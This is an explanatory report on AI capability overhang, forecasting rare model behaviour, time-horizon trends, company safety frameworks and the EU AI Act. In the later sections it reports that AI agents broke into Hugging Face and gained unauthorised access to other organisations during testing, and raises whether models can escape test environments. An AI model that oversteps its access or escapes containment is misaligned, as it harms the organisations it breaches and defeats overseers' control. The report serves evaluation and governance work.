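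Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, as with code and mathematics. It has probably brought out less of what models can do at running a small business or working through a series of websites, where success is slow or hard to judge. Even the sceptics mostly accept this. As a rough ceiling, they suggest assuming that with better elicitation a model could do messy tasks about as well as it already does the kinds of task it practised in training. If a model can finish coding jobs that take a person ten hours but fails at a two-hour errand across several websites, a cautious tester would plan for it to manage ten-hour errands. This ceiling could miss unusual talents that no training task measures, possibly including the ability to recognise a columnist from 125 words of a draft.

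The hacking tests suggest that the overhang has shrunk and now depends more on token budgets. In 2024 a better scaffold and a few more tries could triple GPT-4o's score. Current models need less of that help, but they gain more than older models did from a large token budget, which any well-funded user can buy. One rough guess from the sceptical side is that very heavy spending on tokens would make abilities available 6 to 12 months earlier. Even if today's overhang is smaller than GPT-3's, it could matter more, because the hidden part of a current model's ability could be the missing stage of a network attack, whereas GPT-3's users uncovered school arithmetic.

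### Eliciting an ability or creating one

To measure an overhang, researchers have to decide when an improvement brings out something that was already in the model. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a criterion for post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. By their criterion, post-training elicits a capability if it makes the model more likely to do something it could already do within a given budget of attempts and computation. It creates a capability if it lets the model do something it previously could not do within that budget.

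The budget is essential because a language model gives almost every string of words some probability above zero. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can reach in practice. They describe some behaviours as lying in basins, where the model produces them reliably, and others as lying in tails, where they are rare but appear with enough sampling. A third group lies behind barriers, which a model can cross only through a series of unlikely steps, long planning or tool use.

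A large jump in a test score does not show that training has created anything. In many kinds of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. For two possible answers, a and b, the best the model can do under this arrangement is

new odds of a against b = old odds × e^((R_a − R_b) / β)

where R is the reward for each answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gives a good answer once in 10,000 tries and a bad one otherwise. If the good answer's advantage in reward is 7 times β, the model will give it about 10% of the time after training. At 11 times β, it will give it about 86% of the time. A moderate change in training pressure would look like a leap on a test, although the ability was in the tail all along.

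An ability counts as overhang if outsiders elicit it from a released model, but not if they create it, for instance by training the model on new information. The original tests missed something if the ability was already there, but they may have been right about the model as it stood if the ability was added later. A developer that lets anyone download its model has to worry about both kinds of ability, but better prompting before release could have revealed only the first.

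Yuan and colleagues' letter puzzles seem to include both abilities the model already had but rarely showed and abilities that practice created. On two-function problems, retrying largely closed the gap between the unpractised and practised models, so the unpractised model could already produce those answers, though rarely. On harder problems retrying widened the gap, which looks more like practice creating a new ability, at least at that number of attempts. More attempts might change that conclusion, and Li and Liu do not offer a single way to measure the boundary between the two. A hacker who can make 10,000 attempts and tell which one worked can reach behaviours that a user with ten attempts cannot. The same model therefore has a larger overhang for the hacker, and an estimate of the overhang's size means little unless it states how many attempts it assumes.

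### From a thousand tests to a billion uses

Counting failures in tests is a poor way to forecast rare behaviour. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests for a harmful behaviour and never sees it. If the true rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1,000, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the tests cannot rule out rates up to about 0.3%, and a billion uses at that rate would produce about 3 million harmful events. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion in the same way would require about 3 billion clean tests.

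In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small set of tests by measuring how close each one came to failing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If that chance is one in a million for one query and one in 10,000 for another, a tester who took a single response to each would probably see nothing wrong with either, though the second is a hundred times as likely to produce that behaviour.

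As the number of queries grows, the most dangerous one among them tends to become more dangerous, and Jones and colleagues found that it often does so in a regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a higher score. The statistics of extreme values suggests that, for the highest scores,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to rarer queries. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from tests and the rest from the line.

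| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by two-thirds, so the danger rises quickly even though no test has produced a harmful response.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries per substance, and the researchers measured how likely each query was to produce a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

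Across all the settings in the main experiment, some of which started from only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts came that close. The average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so in absolute terms the average error was under two percentage points. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, and the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

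The experiments mostly measured propensity, because the models had the information but normally declined to give it. In principle, the same approach could forecast rare successes at a difficult task, but a tester would first have to name the task and be able to recognise success.

The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers adapt and users try models in new settings. If a developer tests a model with 1,000 requests to name the plants in a photograph, the fitted line can forecast what a million more such requests might produce, but not what happens when a user first asks where the photograph was taken. Even for familiar requests, the experiments extrapolated to at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 tests requires extrapolating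 by a factor of a million.

Measuring a small probability that a query elicits a harmful response can take thousands of responses per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by sampling from a copy of the model whose internal activity has been adjusted so that it refuses less often. The method weights each response by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful response, that response counts as one-thousandth of one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

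Angell and colleagues also put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without using any trick to get round refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the responses. With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge made fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's responses.

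Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so a test of one phrasing is a poor guide to what users will see. Estimates of that probability, averaged over a whole set of requests, did predict typical and worst-case harm on requests outside the set. That helps with new wordings of a known kind of request, but a new kind of use is a much larger change.

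### A few abilities behind many tasks

New uses might be easier to forecast if success at most tasks depends on a few underlying abilities. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared the scores of about 100 public models on standard tests. Three measures that combined these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. With these measures, they could predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from data on weaker models and simpler tests. They could also predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help as models improved.

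Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, grade the questions instead, using 18 scales such as how much specialised knowledge or logical reasoning each question demands. They then profile each model's abilities on the same scales. They tried the method on 15 models and 63 tasks. With about 88% accuracy, it predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would answer individual questions correctly, and its advantage over other methods was greatest on tasks and tests it had not seen. The 88% needs to be compared with a baseline, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success would be 80% accurate.

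Once somebody thinks of a task, such as identifying a garden from a photograph, a tester could quickly grade its demands and estimate a model's chance of success before building a proper test. Testers could do this for thousands of ideas and reserve full elicitation for the worrying ones.

Both methods are weakest when a task needs a skill that the common measures barely capture. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested knew both facts about each fictional couple but could not combine them without writing out the steps, so a profile of their knowledge would have wrongly predicted success. Forecasts from weaker models are also limited when those models almost always fail, because there is little data to show where success begins to rise. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever built a working Firefox exploit, so a curve fitted to models up to that point would have given little warning of when a jump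 like Claude Mythos Preview's would come.

### Trend forecasts and later events

Some forecasts plot the best models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete, and extend the line rather than naming specific tasks. AISI has done this for hacking. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or growth of 5.9 times a year. To check whether this estimate depended on any one model, AISI left each out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

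Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its earlier check on individual models was sensible, but it could only show how well the trend line fitted models that already existed. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, also found an acceleration. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

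METR's measurements on software tasks also show rapid progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, set at 50% success, and found that it was doubling about every seven months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so at that rate it would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models. A forecaster using only older models could not have predicted the change in training that produced reasoning models.

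People can also overcorrect. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January 2026 forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, decided that 24 hours was much too low and guessed over 100. The January forecast was closer to November's figure of 27 hours, but the tasks had changed in between, so the comparison is loose.

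Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for very long tasks. Debugging one program is hard to share among several people, but a project of several months usually breaks into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces and hand them to one another, they might make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project need to understand the whole. To the extent that it does work, groups of agents could exceed what a horizon measured on single agents suggests.

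### Whether the trends overstate real work

The exact horizons are much less certain than the pace at which they grow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

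Doubling a time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

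Other critics say the tasks are too tidy, as does Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The strongest recent evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such data with time horizons he estimated from the models' scores on a general index. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks agents managed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models on 1 September, he estimated 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

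Those figures look less bleak at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running models. A 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam's gap may also come partly from his conversion from the index and from impossible tasks in the companies' own sets. If more than one task in five were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any task length.

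Models showed a similar weakness in METR's newer tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Low scores on such tasks could mean that models lack judgement or that nobody has yet elicited it, and the tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

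The critics make a good case against using these trends to forecast how much of a researcher's job AI can do, but their case is weaker for hacking. An attacker may be content with one success in twenty, while an employer wants work that is right at least 80% of the time. Many steps in an attack are also easy to check, as are the tasks on which the trends are steepest. However, AISI's trend does not cover defended networks.

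### Forecasts when the use is new

Forecasts based on trends in task length work best for unforeseen combinations of skills, because they do not depend on knowing what the tasks are for. If models become able to complete tasks twice as long, they will probably get better at some tasks that nobody has thought of, as well as those on the testers' list. Testers can use such a trend to judge how soon to expect stronger abilities and how often to repeat the tests. The trend does not show which combinations to look for, and it can badly understate the pace of progress, as the cyber trend already has.

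Forecasts of rare behaviour can account for growth in the same kinds of use. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating their measurements while a model is in service, so that the fitted line reflects current requests. The forecast would then include a new use soon after the first people tried it, but only if the developer was already looking for the harm it caused.

The forecasts that fail outright are those of total harm, such as a claim that a model will cause fewer than ten harmful events in a billion uses. Suppose tests have shown that the familiar 99.9% of uses will cause about one such event. The remaining 0.1% is a million uses of kinds nobody has tested. If one in 1,000 of those is harmful, they will cause 1,000 events, and the tests of the other 99.9% will have been almost no help in forecasting the total.

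In July 2026, OpenAI reported that during limited, monitored use, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had not captured. It explained that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss such behaviour because a persistent model has more opportunities to take an unwanted action. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, and that developers also need to monitor models closely and be able to pause them or return to an earlier state.

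## How safety frameworks and European rules treat untested abilities

If no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, developers need written rules for handling abilities they have not tested. The leading companies set these out in safety frameworks, their published policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to them. European Union law adds duties that a regulator can enforce.

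### How much testing the companies promise

None of the three leading developers' current frameworks sets a minimum amount of elicitation in tokens, hours or money. The most specific is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says tests should approximate everything the attacker in a threat model could extract. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning it. OpenAI still treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

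In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind also uses, Google promises to use "appropriate" scaffolds and computation but doesn't define "appropriate". Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, so its tests need to be conservative. It also concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2023 version specified using 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date and that nobody yet knew how large the buffer should be. It replaced them with requirements to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further research would improve the results.

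Anthropic had a point, because better elicitation raised scores steeply on hacking tests but barely moved them on medical questions, so no single multiple would suit both. But an outsider with access to the records could have checked whether Anthropic spent 1%, while it is a matter of opinion whether Anthropic matched an attacker's expected effort.

Google keeps a safety margin by setting "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it becomes dangerous, though Google's framework doesn't specify how far below the danger level these thresholds are. If a model reaches one but Google judges the model still far from dangerous, Google may move the threshold.

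OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets the law. It did something similar with its Astra model in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, its highest level. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

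This is a sensible way to handle incomplete tests, since uncertainty leads to more caution. But OpenAI could apply it to Astra only because hacking was already on its list.

### What happens after a discovery

The frameworks say much more about new models than about new discoveries in old ones.

| Framework | When an assessment is due | What a discovery in a released model triggers |
|---|---|---|
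| Anthropic | Every 3–6 months, and on release of a significantly more capable model | Nothing specific before the next report |
| OpenAI | Before a release or major change that could plausibly cross a threshold existing safeguards don't address | A review of its tests "as needed" |
| Google | Before a new frontier model's first release, and for later versions whose new abilities could undermine the earlier safety argument | Possible updates to its risk assessment and safeguards |

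OpenAI's rule explicitly covers significant new features, so it could require a new assessment when the company connects a model to the web. When a customer builds a scaffold, OpenAI has only the looser duty to watch for better elicitation techniques and update its tests, because it did not make the change itself.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. No such deadline applies when a user finds a hazardous ability in a model already on sale. If that happened just after a scheduled report, the policy might not require Anthropic to publish anything about it for six months. Anthropic could act sooner, and it runs bug bounties and other programmes to find ways around its safeguards. But a framework is most useful when it requires a company to do what it might otherwise put off.

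The companies also differ on when they would pause development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not provide adequate protections. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

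OpenAI's framework is stricter as written. If a model reaches the critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way after Astra had come close to the threshold.

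### Harms that are not on the list

OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm and build a test that measures the risk. A hazard that arises from an unanticipated combination of skills meets neither condition until somebody discovers it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so helping a stalker find someone's home from a selfie would not qualify. Google similarly bases its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to harm, although it says it keeps looking for new areas of risk.

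*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Overall, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps have known remedies.

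The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they predate the current Anthropic and Google frameworks. They also depend on the choice of standard, since aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. Still, Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model has not changed, which applies directly to abilities discovered after release.

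Companies have a legal reason to make vague promises in their safety frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A promise to do "appropriate" elicitation is much harder to break than a promise to devote 1% of computation to it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding. The European Commission says developers must evaluate advanced models, and carefully assess their safeguards, before placing them on the EU market. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

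A code of practice supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but it sets out how developers can demonstrate that they comply, including through European Commission-backed requirements for external evaluation. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, addresses unexpected abilities more directly than the companies' own frameworks do:

- Signatories include open-ended testing in their evaluations, with the aim of finding unexpected behaviour and emergent abilities. Their elicitation should at least match what people likely to misuse the model could manage.
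- After release, they gather information on whether the risks are still acceptable. If something seriously undermines the original safety argument, they update the report they gave the AI Office.
- They report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

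The code does not define how much open-ended testing is enough, and it hardly could, given how many combinations there are. A developer could run a short, unimaginative search and argue that it had complied. The duty to update the safety argument may therefore matter more. According to OpenAI's governance framework, the company records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might no longer hold. For example, an outside scaffold might double the model's score on a hacking test. Listing that condition would give the company a reason to reopen the decision before anyone was hurt, but this works only for changes the company can foresee.

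Incident reports come later because they depend on harm. A user who finds that a model can combine two skills dangerously, and tells nobody, has not caused an incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that although the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, a similar case may not be.

### Whether the law covers tests that go wrong

The Act's first enforcement dispute is about what AI agents did during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

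According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

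Citing a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a developer places them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that the duties to evaluate models and report incidents therefore start too late to cover a model that escapes from an internal test. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *You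 Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases.

Most of OpenAI's agents were copies of the unreleased research model, but some were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption is harder to apply to the Sol copies because that model was already public, although OpenAI could argue that the test itself was research.

If the exemption covers these tests, the Act requires developers to look for dangerous abilities but does little to make them do so safely. If it doesn't, developers may become reluctant to run the most revealing tests, which use large token budgets and have safeguards turned off. Regulating how developers contain such tests, without restricting what they test for, would be one way to limit both problems. OpenAI has voluntarily moved in that direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,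 published in September, says developers should have to document a safety argument before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run.

### Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

A developer can also accept that its tests will miss something and try to limit the damage. In a staged release, it gives a model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This exposes the model to people with unexpected ideas while it is still easy to change course, but a small group is unlikely to include anyone with a rare idea. If one user in 100,000 would try a particular dangerous combination, a trial with 1,000 typical users has only a 1% chance of including one. A trial with 100,000 users has a 63% chance, but a release that large is hardly restricted. The developer can improve a small trial's chances by choosing inventive users.

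Delaying a model's wider release also leaves some defenders without a useful tool, because a model that can attack software can also repair it. While Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to fix their systems, other defenders did not have it. The case for delay is therefore strongest when early users can reduce the danger for everyone else, for instance by repairing software that millions of people use.

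Monitoring can continue for as long as the developer hosts the model. It adds computing overhead, about 20% for OpenAI's new system according to Constantin. It also reduces users' privacy, because software or staff have to examine what people write, including questions about their health or legal troubles. Unfamiliar combinations can reduce privacy further. If someone splits a job into harmless-looking requests, as the researcher who identified Anthropic's interviewees did, a monitor has to link them to see the purpose. Deleting records quickly protects users, but if someone discovers a hazardous ability a year later, the developer can no longer check who has already used it.

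Withdrawing a hosted model can be quick. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended access, which affected users in Europe and elsewhere, according to China Daily (2026). Even harmless services built on those models lost access to them.

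A narrower step is to remove one tool or lower the token budget, but the developer has to be sure that the combination can't work without the tool or the extra tokens. Removing o3's ability to zoom in on photos might not have stopped people from working out where they were taken, because GPT-4o could often do it without zooming.

None of these measures works once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. Google's framework notes that publishing weights may also let people remove any safeguards. A developer should therefore leave a wider safety margin before publishing weights than before offering the same model through its own service, and should test what the model can do after fine-tuning. Publishing weights also has benefits, including for research on this subject. Much of the work on how models combine skills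 used Llama and Mistral models that anyone could download and retrain.

Open models also limit what a developer can achieve by restricting its own models. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind at hacking. If that gap holds, withdrawing a hosted model would give defenders only about that long to prepare before others could download a similar one.
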